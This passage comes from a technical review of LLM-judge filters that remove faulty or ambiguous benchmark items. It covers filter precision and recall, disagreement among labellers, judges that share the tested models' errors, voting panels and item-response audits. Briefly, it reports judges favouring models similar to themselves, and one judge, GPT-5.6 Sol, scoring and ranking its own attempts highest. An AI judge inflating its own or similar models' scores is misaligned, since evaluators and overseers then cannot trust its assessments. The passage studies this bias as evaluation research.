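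The kept cases are encouraging but much less informative. One of the 53 distractors was co-correct, a rate of 1.9% with a confidence interval from about 0.3% to 10%. Recall is even harder to estimate, because the audit counted distractors while the table counts items. The two counts often match, since the typical AmbigQA question has only one distractor. If we treat them as equal throughout, the filter would have caught about 132 ambiguous items and missed 38, for a recall of 78%. With two co-correct distractors among the 53, the estimate would be 63%, and with none it would be 100%. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the filter misses a large share of ambiguous items or almost none.

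A second labeller would also have shown how many of the 75 decisions were open to dispute. The filter is text-only, so its errors are mostly about facts and wording. A multimodal judge can also misread the image, so neither the 36% nor the 1.9% is an estimate for a multimodal filter. The closest figures for images are AutoConverter's human-checked scores, which combine several kinds of fault.

### When experts disagree about the right label

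*Healthy LLMs?*, the benchmark on British public health guidance, shows that a filter can change between testing and use and that human labels can be uncertain. The UK Health Security Agency team that built it used Llama-3-70B to look for invalid questions, including those with missing context, unclear options, wrong answer keys or multiple correct answers. Because the team could easily generate new questions, it was willing to lose many valid ones to catch more invalid ones.

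In a test on low-quality early drafts of questions, the judge flagged 44% of the drafts. Removing them would have cut the share of invalid questions from about 16% to about 8%. Out of every 100 drafts, the filter would have removed 11 or 12 of the 16 invalid ones and kept 56 drafts, four or five of them invalid. Its recall was therefore about 72% and its precision 26%. It would also have rejected nearly 40% of the valid questions.

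The builders switched to a better question-writing model before running the filter on the actual benchmark, and the judge then flagged only 1,226 of 15,666 questions. Experts reviewed 800 questions from the finished benchmark and found 5.5% invalid, mostly because a distractor was as good as the intended answer. If the same rate applied to all 14,440 questions that passed the filter, about 794 invalid ones got through. Recall would then be at most 1,226/(1,226 + 794), or 61%, assuming every flag was right. If precision was still 26%, recall was only 29%. Labelling a sample of the removed questions would have narrowed this range.

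The low recall is plausible because a better writer makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are mostly subtle. It also shows why a builder should audit the final version of the filter on the final kind of item. *Healthy LLMs?* does at least report the figure that matters most to the benchmark's users, the share of faulty questions they will receive.

All of these calculations treat the experts' final labels as true, but the two experts agreed on only 81% of the 150 early drafts, with a kappa of 0.39. Both figures would result if, for example, each expert called 28 questions invalid but only 14 of those were the same. They would then agree on 122 of the 150 questions, mostly because neither saw a problem, but on only a third of the 42 questions that at least one of them rejected.

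If two experts each flag the same number of questions as ambiguous but agree on only half of them, measuring one expert against the other gives a precision and recall of 50%. A judge with the same results might be as good as a human expert, or it might be making mistakes that no expert would make, and readers can't tell which from the two percentages alone. Builders should therefore report how well the labellers agreed with each other as well as how well the judge agreed with them.

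Discussion produces a single label for each question, but a different group might have chosen a different one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' correction assumes that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes, so its confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. A simple way to expose it is to calculate recall with and without the disputed questions. If the judge flags all 14 questions that both experts rejected and seven of the 28 that only one rejected, its recall is 100% on the undisputed questions and 50% on all 42.

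Clearer instructions can remove some of the disagreement. Under the guide for the 800-question review, reviewers accept a question if the key is the best option and reject it if a distractor is clearly more accurate, but the guide has no separate rule for ties, which are the usual problem with co-correct distractors. The reviewers dealt with unclear cases by labelling the first 150 questions in pairs and discussing every difference, after which a single reviewer labelled each of the other 650. For a visual benchmark, reviewers could include borderline pictures in the first round and decide, for instance, whether "light blue" correctly describes a cyan cup.

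## When the judge and the tested models make the same mistakes

Precision and recall count a filter's mistakes but don't show which questions they affect. Two filters could each raise 90 false alarms on the same benchmark and change its scores very differently. Removing 90 random questions makes the benchmark smaller but leaves scores about the same, while removing 90 questions that language models tend to get wrong makes the benchmark easier for them.

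The second outcome is a risk because the judge is usually the same kind of system as the models it helps test. The judge and a tested model share errors when they make the same mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce.

### Shared false alarms and shared misses

Suppose the woman in the market photograph is holding a paper bag of bread, and the oranges are on the stall just behind it. "A bag of oranges" is now plainly wrong, so the item is sound, and a model that misreads the scene and picks that distractor should lose the point. But if the judge misreads the scene in the same way, it flags the item and the builder deletes it. This shared false alarm raises the scores of the models that would have failed the item. Rewriting the distractor has much the same effect, because it removes the wrong answer those models would have picked.

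In the original photograph, the oranges are in the bag, so "a bag of oranges" is a co-correct distractor. If the judge misses the oranges, the item stays in the benchmark. Models that also miss them pick "a paper bag" and get the point. A model that detects the oranges has two defensible options, and it loses the point if it picks "a bag of oranges". Because of this shared miss, a more observant model can score lower than a less observant one.

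### How much the score changes

Let *f* be the share of items that the filter flags. A model's accuracy on all the items is a weighted average of its accuracy on the two groups:

*A*(all) = (1 − *f*) × *A*(kept) + *f* × *A*(flagged).

Deleting the flagged items therefore changes the model's score by

*A*(kept) − *A*(all) = *f* × (*A*(kept) − *A*(flagged)).

The score rises if the model does worse on the flagged items than on the kept ones, and it rises more when the filter flags more items.

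In the audit example, the judge wrongly flagged 90 of 900 sound items. Suppose a model answers 80% of the 900 correctly, or 720. If the false alarms are unrelated to the model's mistakes, it should also score about 80% on the 90, and deleting them should barely change its score. If it scores only 50% on the 90, it has 45 right answers there and 675 on the other 810, so deleting the 90 raises its score on sound items from 80% to 83.3%. The formula gives the same rise, 0.10 × (83.3 − 50), or 3.3 points, although the model has not improved.

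It doesn't take a very close match between the two sets of mistakes to produce this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same true-or-false claims. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are both wrong on a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

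of the false claims. In the example, *p*₁ is the judge's false-alarm rate of 10% and *p*₂ is the model's error rate of 20%. Unrelated mistakes would coincide on 2% of the sound items, or 18. A correlation of 0.25 raises this to 5%, or 45, which is the number in the example. Gorbett and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of 15 open models, after adjusting for some models' habit of answering yes. Judging a claim is not the same task as answering a question about a picture, but the example is not extreme. In the worst case, the model fails all 90 flagged items and its score rises to 88.9%.

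Some of the rise after filtering is legitimate, because ambiguous items were lowering the score. Suppose the same model matches the answer key on half of the 100 ambiguous items, including half of the 60 that the judge catches. It scores 77.0% on the full benchmark and 81.8% on the 850 items that remain. If the false alarms had been unrelated to its mistakes, it would have scored 78.6% after filtering. The builder sees only the total gain of 4.8 points and can't tell that 1.6 are legitimate and 3.2 come from false alarms that coincide with the model's mistakes.

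Shared false alarms can also create a score gap between equally accurate models. A second model that has 80% accuracy on the sound items but makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's still scores 80.0% after the deletions. The first model, which resembles the judge, now scores 3.3 points higher.

Shared mistakes matter on the 40 ambiguous items that the judge leaves in. If one model always misses the second answer and picks the key, while another recognizes both answers and chooses at random, the second model will match the key on 20 fewer items on average. That puts it 2.4 percentage points behind on the 850 items left after filtering. If both models recognize the second answers that the judge caught, and choose at random on those items, the gap before filtering was 2.0 points. The filter therefore halves the share of ambiguous items but slightly widens this unfair gap.

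In *DatBench*, the judge sees only items that all 27 screened models failed, so those models score zero on the deleted items. Every deletion raises their scores, whether or not the item was faulty. On the chart benchmark ChartQAPro, which lost 17.2% of its items, a screened model that scores 60% on the remaining items would have scored 49.7% on the full set.

### An experiment with pairs of sentences

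The most direct measurement of these effects comes from grammar tests. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied benchmarks made of minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The benchmark labels one sentence as acceptable, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Each pair is a little like an item with a single distractor.

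They chose datasets that include each person's judgements:

- **BLiMP** (English): 348 pairs, with about 20 crowd workers judging each one.
- **QFrBLiMP** (Quebec French): 1,693 pairs, with 12 native speakers judging each one.
- **BLiMP-NL** (Dutch): 756 pairs, used later for a replication, in which native speakers rated single sentences.

In English and French, a pair counts as unsupported if at most half of the people chose the sentence that the benchmark labels as acceptable. There were 19 such pairs in English and 112 in French, and a similar measure based on ratings found 38 in Dutch. An unsupported pair is not always faulty, because people may speak different dialects. Other unsupported pairs may have a wrong label or two acceptable sentences, and only those with two acceptable sentences resemble a question with a co-correct distractor.

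Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna acted as validators, the equivalent of judges. Each model checked every pair in two ways. In the forced-choice version, it picked the more natural sentence and flagged the pair if its choice disagreed with the label. In the rating version, it scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5 and flagged the pair if the labelled sentence didn't score higher. The three models and two versions made six validators, and a majority vote of the three forced-choice validators served as a seventh.

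Tang and Qu preregistered their measures and decision rules in two plans. They locked the first before any validator produced output and the second before they scored any tested model.

To compare validators with people, they repeatedly set aside one, three or five of the human judges as a panel and used the remaining judges as the reference. The English results were:

| Validator | Recall of unsupported pairs | Precision | Agreement with the human majority |
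|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.869 |
| Three people | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.919 |
| Five people | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.934 |
| Models, forced choice | 0.09–0.20 | 0.21–0.36 | 0.937–0.953 |
| Majority of those three | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.949 |
| Models, ratings | 0.38–0.52 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.812–0.901 |

The forced-choice validators agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported pairs, while one person found 47%. They rarely disagreed with the labels, and most of the labels were right. Using ratings instead of forced choices identified more unsupported pairs but also produced many more false alarms.

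The low recall may be partly specific to the English set. In French, the forced-choice validators found 38% to 46% of the unsupported pairs, close to the 50% that one person found. The rating validators found 68% to 75%. The English comparison also depends on only 19 unsupported pairs. In the preregistered test, the best validator did worse overall than three people, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

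### What the filter did to the models' scores

Tang and Qu then tested ten open language models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from seven developers. For their main filter, they used Gemini's ratings, which had the best balance of precision and recall in English. To isolate false alarms, they looked only at pairs that most people supported.

Across the English and French data, the tested models were on average 18.9 points less accurate on the supported pairs that the filter flagged than on those it kept (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). All ten models were less accurate on the flagged pairs under all seven validators. Contested labels don't explain the gap, because it was still 16.4 points among pairs that at least three-quarters of people supported.

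Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random did not change it. Some of that rise is justified because some of the flagged pairs are unsupported.

In French, the judge's filter removed 426 pairs, but native speakers had rejected only 85 of them. It kept 27 of the 112 pairs that they had rejected. The ten models' average accuracy was 81.9% on the full set, 84.4% after removing the pairs that people rejected, and 87.8% after the judge's filter. By the score-change formula, their accuracy on the 426 removed pairs was about 64%. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate fell from 12.1% to 9.0% with the human filter and to 5.6% with the judge's filter, a drop of more than half without any change to the tested model.

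Most of the validators and most of the tested models were wrong about the same French pair. The labelled sentence has the word "copinages" where the other has the English loanword "plugs". Although 92% of native speakers chose "copinages", six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the labelled sentence. The validators made the opposite mistake on an English pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". None of them flagged it, although people split evenly between the two sentences. The tested models also split evenly, so half of them gained a point on a question that people didn't agree on.

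Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models were trained on similar text, so they treat the same sentences as unnatural. Their data show that the mistakes coincide but do not establish the cause.

### Reasons for caution about the result

The filter hardly changed the ranking. At most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. In French, nine of the ten models gained similar amounts, between 5.7 and 7.0 points. That 1.3-point spread could still reorder leading models that are less than a point apart, but the study included no such models.

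Pairs that people flagged were also harder for the models. Among pairs that the other judges supported, those that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder than the rest, and those that a majority of three people flagged were 21.7 points harder. Some of the effect would therefore appear with human reviewers too. All seven validators produced a larger gap than one person did. The forced-choice validators and their majority vote also produced a larger gap than the three-person majority, by 5.8 to 10.5 points, though chance could explain one of these four differences. The rating validators, including the main filter, produced about the same gap as the three-person majority.

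French was the only language in which the tested models' average score was higher with the judge's filter than with the human one, by 3.4 points. In English and Dutch, the two filters gave practically the same average. The English filter removed only 31 pairs, which left little room for a difference.

In the Dutch replication, Tang and Qu kept the same filter, tested models and criteria, and fixed the translated prompts before seeing any results. Supported pairs that the filter flagged were 13.4 points harder, and removing all the flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal. Both results met the criteria set in advance, but the comparison with people was weaker. Pairs that one person flagged were 8.5 points harder. The gap was larger for all seven validators, but clearly larger for only one.

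The prompt most like a pairwise ambiguity check showed the validator the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. Tang and Qu added this prompt after seeing their main results. In English, its recall was 0.28 to 0.40, better than forced choice but below one person's 0.47. Across English and French, the supported pairs the validator flagged were 14.2 to 18.9 points harder, and removing everything it flagged raised scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points more than random removal. Showing the label therefore didn't stop the false alarms from falling on hard pairs. However, this difficulty gap was about the same as for one person's flags and smaller than for three people's. In Dutch, the gap depended heavily on the validator, ranging from 21.0 points for Gemini to 2.1 for Claude, which is not clearly different from zero.

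The study used no images and tested only small models. Models with similar training text are also likely to agree on grammatical preferences. The 18.9-point result may therefore not hold for a visual benchmark.

### Wrong answers that coincide across developers

Other researchers have tested whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. One set had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so two models choosing randomly among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

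Having the same developer explains little of this overlap. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first set, and 6.6 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

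The overlap also appears when models act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 labels may be open to dispute.

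A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models made the same mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent.

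Two models can also fail the same items because the items are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two question sets from Kim and colleagues with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. The excess correlation between models mostly shrank, and in some cases became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' results, so it can't distinguish a question that misleads every model from a hard one. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as other developers' models were added.

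One way to separate the two explanations is to use human results. Kohli shuffled each judge's mistakes among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserved the effect of difficulty for people but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of the overlap in that experiment was on items that were hard for models for some reason other than human disagreement.

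The reason the judge and the tested models make the same mistakes affects which models gain from filtering. If the judge wrongly flags items that are hard for every model, deleting them raises every model's score and makes the benchmark easier. If the judge wrongly flags items because of a particular misconception, the models that share it gain more than the others. The score-change formula applies in both cases because it depends only on how well each model does on the flagged items.

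### Judges that favour similar models

Kim and colleagues also measured how shared mistakes affect scores when one model marks other models' answers. As judges, they used the most accurate model from each developer or model family, treating its answers as the key. Each judge scored models less accurate than itself too high and more accurate models too low. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

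The reason follows from how such a judge awards points. It gives credit for a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, and withholds credit for a right answer if it is wrong itself. The difference between the judged score and the true one is therefore

(share of items where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong).

If the judge and the tested models made unrelated mistakes, the judge would understate the scores of weaker models too. Suppose a judge answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and a model answers 70% correctly. Their answers would match on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 × ⅓, or 58%, of the questions, 12 points below the model's true score. The judge would overstate the score only if the two often chose the same wrong answer.

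Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κₚ = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected)).

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is *c*(observed). If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *m* options, then

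*c*(expected) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1).

The second term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options should agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they give the same answer on 75%, κₚ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a simple comparison of which questions each model fails.

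The experiment used 8,707 questions that make sense with or without answer options. Thirty-nine models answered each question in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The experiment used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without access to the correct answer.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could arise because good models resemble good judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for the tested models' accuracy. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored ten points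 higher on the multiple-choice version.

Models' mistakes may also be growing more similar. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. This conclusion is less certain because Jo and colleagues used a richer model of difficulty and reached a different result on some of the same kind of data.

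### From marking answers to filtering items

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested a filter, so applying their results to one is an inference. A judge that shares a model's error when marking answers gives the model a point for a wrong answer. If the judge is filtering items instead, the same error leads it to treat the distractor that the model would pick as also correct and remove the item as ambiguous, so the model's mistake again doesn't lower its score.

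The inference is weaker when the judge can see the answer key. Seeing the key may reduce shared false alarms but increase shared misses. The closest evidence comes from Tang and Qu's prompt that shows the judge the label. With that prompt, the judge's false alarms still tended to fall on pairs that models found hard.

Some filters are especially likely to reject sound questions when the judge and the tested models make the same mistakes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such filter, used on text questions that require web searches and are apparently for training a model. It drops a question if a model prefers a common alternative answer to the recorded one, or decides that both satisfy the question. This should catch many wrong recorded answers and ambiguous questions. But if the alternative is common because models tend to make the same mistake, a judge with the same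 tendency will discard a sound question.

The risk may be greater when the judge also writes the questions. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that machine translation test material written by a model favoured that model, even when they instructed it to vary the material. The study concerns writing and scoring tests, not filtering them, but systems such as AutoConverter use the same model to write and check distractors.

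### Shared mistakes about images

Models also tend to fail the same questions about images. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. These correlations aren't adjusted for question difficulty, and faulty questions that lower every model's score would also raise them. The models also wrote short answers instead of choosing from options.

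*CaTS-Bench* (2025), a time-series benchmark, gives figures that fit more directly into the score-change formula. The paper split multiple-choice questions by whether the multimodal model Qwen 2.5 Omni answered them correctly, then tested five other models on both groups.

| Model | Questions Qwen got right | Questions Qwen got wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
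| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% | 19 points |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% | 15 points |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Llama-3.2 | 54% | 49% | 5 points |

If a filter deleted 10% of a benchmark and the deleted items had the same gap, InternVL 2.5's score would rise by 2.9 points and SmolVLM's by 0.5, changing the difference between them by 2.4 points. This calculation assumes that a judge flags the items it would answer incorrectly, which is only partly true when it can see the answer key. The builders wanted the harder questions, so they used the same overlap to select them and released them as a separate set.

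All twelve models tested on MMGist failed some of the same items, even though the models came from five developers. Yuan and colleagues confirmed a fault in fewer than a third of those items, so the failures are another sign of shared mistakes. The rest of the items may be sound, but a judge similar to the tested models could easily mistake them for faulty ones.

The judge and the tested models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they ignore the same parts of a picture. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that mattered to the question and measured how much six models' answers changed. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the output barely changed for 40% to 97% of the items. The models also tended to be unresponsive on the same items. Their rankings of items by responsiveness had an average correlation of 0.40 overall and 0.37 for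 models from different families.

The visual information had often reached the model. On 83 items where one model's output had barely changed, a simple classifier could detect the blur from each model's internal image data with 72% to 79% accuracy. However, the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of these items. If a judge and a tested model both fail to use the part of the picture with the oranges, the judge will keep the item and the tested model will choose the answer marked correct.

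A model can be right even if its answer hardly changes when the relevant part of the image is blurred, since it may not need the blurred detail. On the yes-or-no benchmark POPE, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on the fifth of items where blurring affected its answers least and zero on the fifth where blurring affected them most. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions, the order reversed, with error rates of 15.0% and 25.0% respectively. But Zhang also shows six items that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant part of the image hardly changed their answers. Some of these models denied that objects in plain view were there, and a judge that made this kind of mistake would miss a distractor that is also correct.

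## Ways to limit the damage from shared errors

Adding more judges is usually the easiest safeguard, but also the least independent, because every new judge is another language model. Audits of answer patterns depend less on the models' judgments, and human review depends on them least.

### Panels from several developers

Suppose that three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of items, and the panel follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the panel is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same item, which happens on

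3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of items. If the three always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong on 20% of items, just like a single judge, and costs three times as much.

Most real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. In a simple model, the judges all give the same verdict on a share ρ of items and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then ρ, and a panel of three is wrong on

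ρ × 20% + (1 − ρ) × 10.4%

of items. With a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured among nine judges, that comes to 14.1%. Six more judges would lower the rate to 9.0%, but no number of judges could bring it below 7.8%, because voting can't correct a mistake that every member makes.

Shared errors also make up more of the remaining mistakes as the panel grows. In this model, they account for 55% of the mistakes made by three judges and 87% of those made by nine. The tested models are likely to make many of the same mistakes as the judges, so a larger panel can be more accurate and still remove sound items that those models fail. Tang and Qu's majority vote of three models had this problem with sentence pairs.

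Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes,

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges provided only 2.2 effective votes, and five would have provided almost as many, 2.0. On the main set of text questions, the panel was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. That figure is probably high for an ambiguity filter, because people disagreed on many of the questions, but it is a good reason not to delete items just because every judge flagged them.

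A benchmark builder can test how much judges' errors overlap before choosing a panel. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two models should both fail a question, given how many other models fail it, and compares this with how often they actually do. Joint failures on easy questions count for more, since difficulty is less likely to explain them. A second measure tests whether two models pick the same wrong option more often than the option's general popularity would predict.

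They applied both measures to 18 text models from six families and used three of the models as judges. The more a judge's errors overlapped with a model's, the more often the judge's approval of that model's answers was mistaken, with correlations of about 0.5. The measures were less useful for combining votes. A majority vote of the three judges was 84.7% accurate, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. Penalising overlap as well raised it only to 88.2%. A builder with a labelled sample should therefore first find out which judges are accurate.

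Judges from different developers may also differ in strictness. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5 scored 1,602 attempts by nine models to carry out real scientific requests. The judges ranked the nine models almost identically, but the average scores they gave ranged from 5.4 to 6.4 out of 10. In 335 cases, two judges accepted an attempt and one rejected it, and 311 of those rejections came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The majority vote therefore mostly reflected the standards of the two more lenient judges. Using a labelled sample to set a separate threshold for each judge would reduce this problem in an ambiguity filter.

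Two of the three judges were also tested models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own attempts 0.83 points higher than the other judges did, and Grok 4.5 scored its own 0.11 points higher. The gap between first and second place was only 0.42 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge that ranked itself first. Brueckner and colleagues recommend keeping tested models off the panel, or adding enough outside judges that the tested models can't form a majority. No person scored the attempts, so the study can't show which judge was right.

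Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models describe their own behaviour, then had people and a panel of models from three developers rate it. For responsiveness, one of five traits, the panel's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions, while human ratings correlated at only 0.18. The difference was only just statistically significant. If it is real, checking agreement among the judges would not have revealed it, because they would share the bias.

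A panel of judges is fairly cheap to run. The *K-Bench* judges opened output files and read a record of each attempt, and their 4,806 assessments cost $997, or about 21 cents each. A pairwise ambiguity check involves less work per call, but a three-judge panel needs 9,000 calls to check 1,000 items with three distractors each.

### Items that strong models miss and weak models pass

An audit of answer patterns uses the tested models' answers instead of a judge's verdict. On a sound item, better models should match the answer key more often. If strong models miss an item that weak ones answer correctly, the item may be flawed. This could happen with the market photograph if only the strong models detected the oranges.

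Item response theory, a method from exam research, makes this idea precise. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item from a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 88% of the time and one with an ability of −1 succeeds 12% of the time.

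Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

An item's ceiling is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the answer key. It should be close to 1 for a sound item and close to 0 for an item with a wrong key. Land and Bikel fit each item once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and flag the item if the second fit is better. On flagged items, therefore, more capable models tend to match the key less often.

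Land and Bikel applied this method to 114 models and 20,986 text items from seven benchmarks. Excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. GPT-5.4 gave these verdicts after reading other strong models' arguments, so the verdicts may share some of those models' errors. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended the benchmark's answer when both options were acceptable.

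Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them is much simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. A benchmark builder who doesn't want to fit a statistical model could start with this ranking.

Wrong keys are easier to find this way than distractors that are also correct. When two options are equally defensible, the strongest models should match the key about half the time, so neither a ceiling of 1 nor a ceiling of 0 fits well. Land and Bikel found that items without a single best answer were mostly further down the ranking.

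Some of the faults came from distractors written by a language model. JudgeBench, a test for judges, reuses questions from MMLU-Pro, and the audit identified six suspicious ones. Land and Bikel traced most of these errors to the step that increased the number of options from four to ten. One question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is among the options, but the answer key gives 198.7. Another asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and both bursting the cell and triggering its self-destruction are defensible answers. Six items are too few to estimate how common the problem is in MMLU-Pro, but the virus question is a clear example of a co-correct distractor, and the tested models' answers helped to expose it.

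*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* flags items whose results have a low or negative correlation with results on the other items, because models that get one sound item right should tend to get the others right too. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine text benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. These faults included wrong answer keys and grading errors as well as ambiguity. Grading errors also made up nearly all the faults in the 100 GSM8K mathematics problems mentioned earlier. The 84% is therefore not the method's precision at finding co-correct distractors.

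Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, changed the items instead. They replaced every distractor with a city name, which should make the answer obvious, and looked for items that small models still got wrong. They found 30 such items among 4,000, but the replacement itself had caused 21 of the failures. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a mammal, every city name is also correct. The other nine items merited review, and three of them had wrong answer keys. On a subset with expert labels, the method found only two of nine known faults.

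This test is poorly suited to catching co-correct distractors because it removes them. If the options are "a paper bag", "Paris", "Nairobi" and "Lima", any model will pick the bag, and the problem with the oranges no longer shows. A better version might keep one original distractor at a time, replace the others, and check whether models split between that distractor and the key. Song and Park did not test this.

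Song and Park's other measures use the probabilities a model gives to each option. One shows whether a single option gets most of the probability not given to the model's first choice, as a distractor that is also correct might. But item rankings on this measure were almost unrelated across models, so Song and Park use it only to describe whole benchmarks.

### Applying these audits to images

There is less evidence for visual benchmarks. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) tested 24 vision-language models on three benchmarks. They gave each model every item in four forms: complete, without the image, without the text, and without either. This let them estimate separately how well a model uses the image, the text and the combination of the two.

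In a test of the method, images or text were swapped between questions until faulty items made up half of each benchmark. The method could then select a tenth of the items that nearly reproduced the original ranking of models and contained less than half as many faulty items as other methods' selections. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also uses swapped images and text in one of its tests. A question paired with the wrong photograph has a much cruder fault than a question with two right answers, so neither test shows that answer patterns can reveal a second right answer to an image question.

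### Errors that answer patterns cannot reveal

Some shared errors can't be detected from answer patterns, because the patterns are still model outputs. If every model misses the oranges and picks "a paper bag", the item looks sound. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which every model except the specialised reward models gave the same answer, because such items don't show differences in ability. On most of them, all the models had matched the benchmark's answer.

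Shared errors can also make a sound item look faulty. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions checked by experts, and they treated all six as false alarms. Weak models had answered these questions almost at random, while many of the stronger ones had chosen the same plausible distractor, which is the same pattern a wrong answer key would produce.

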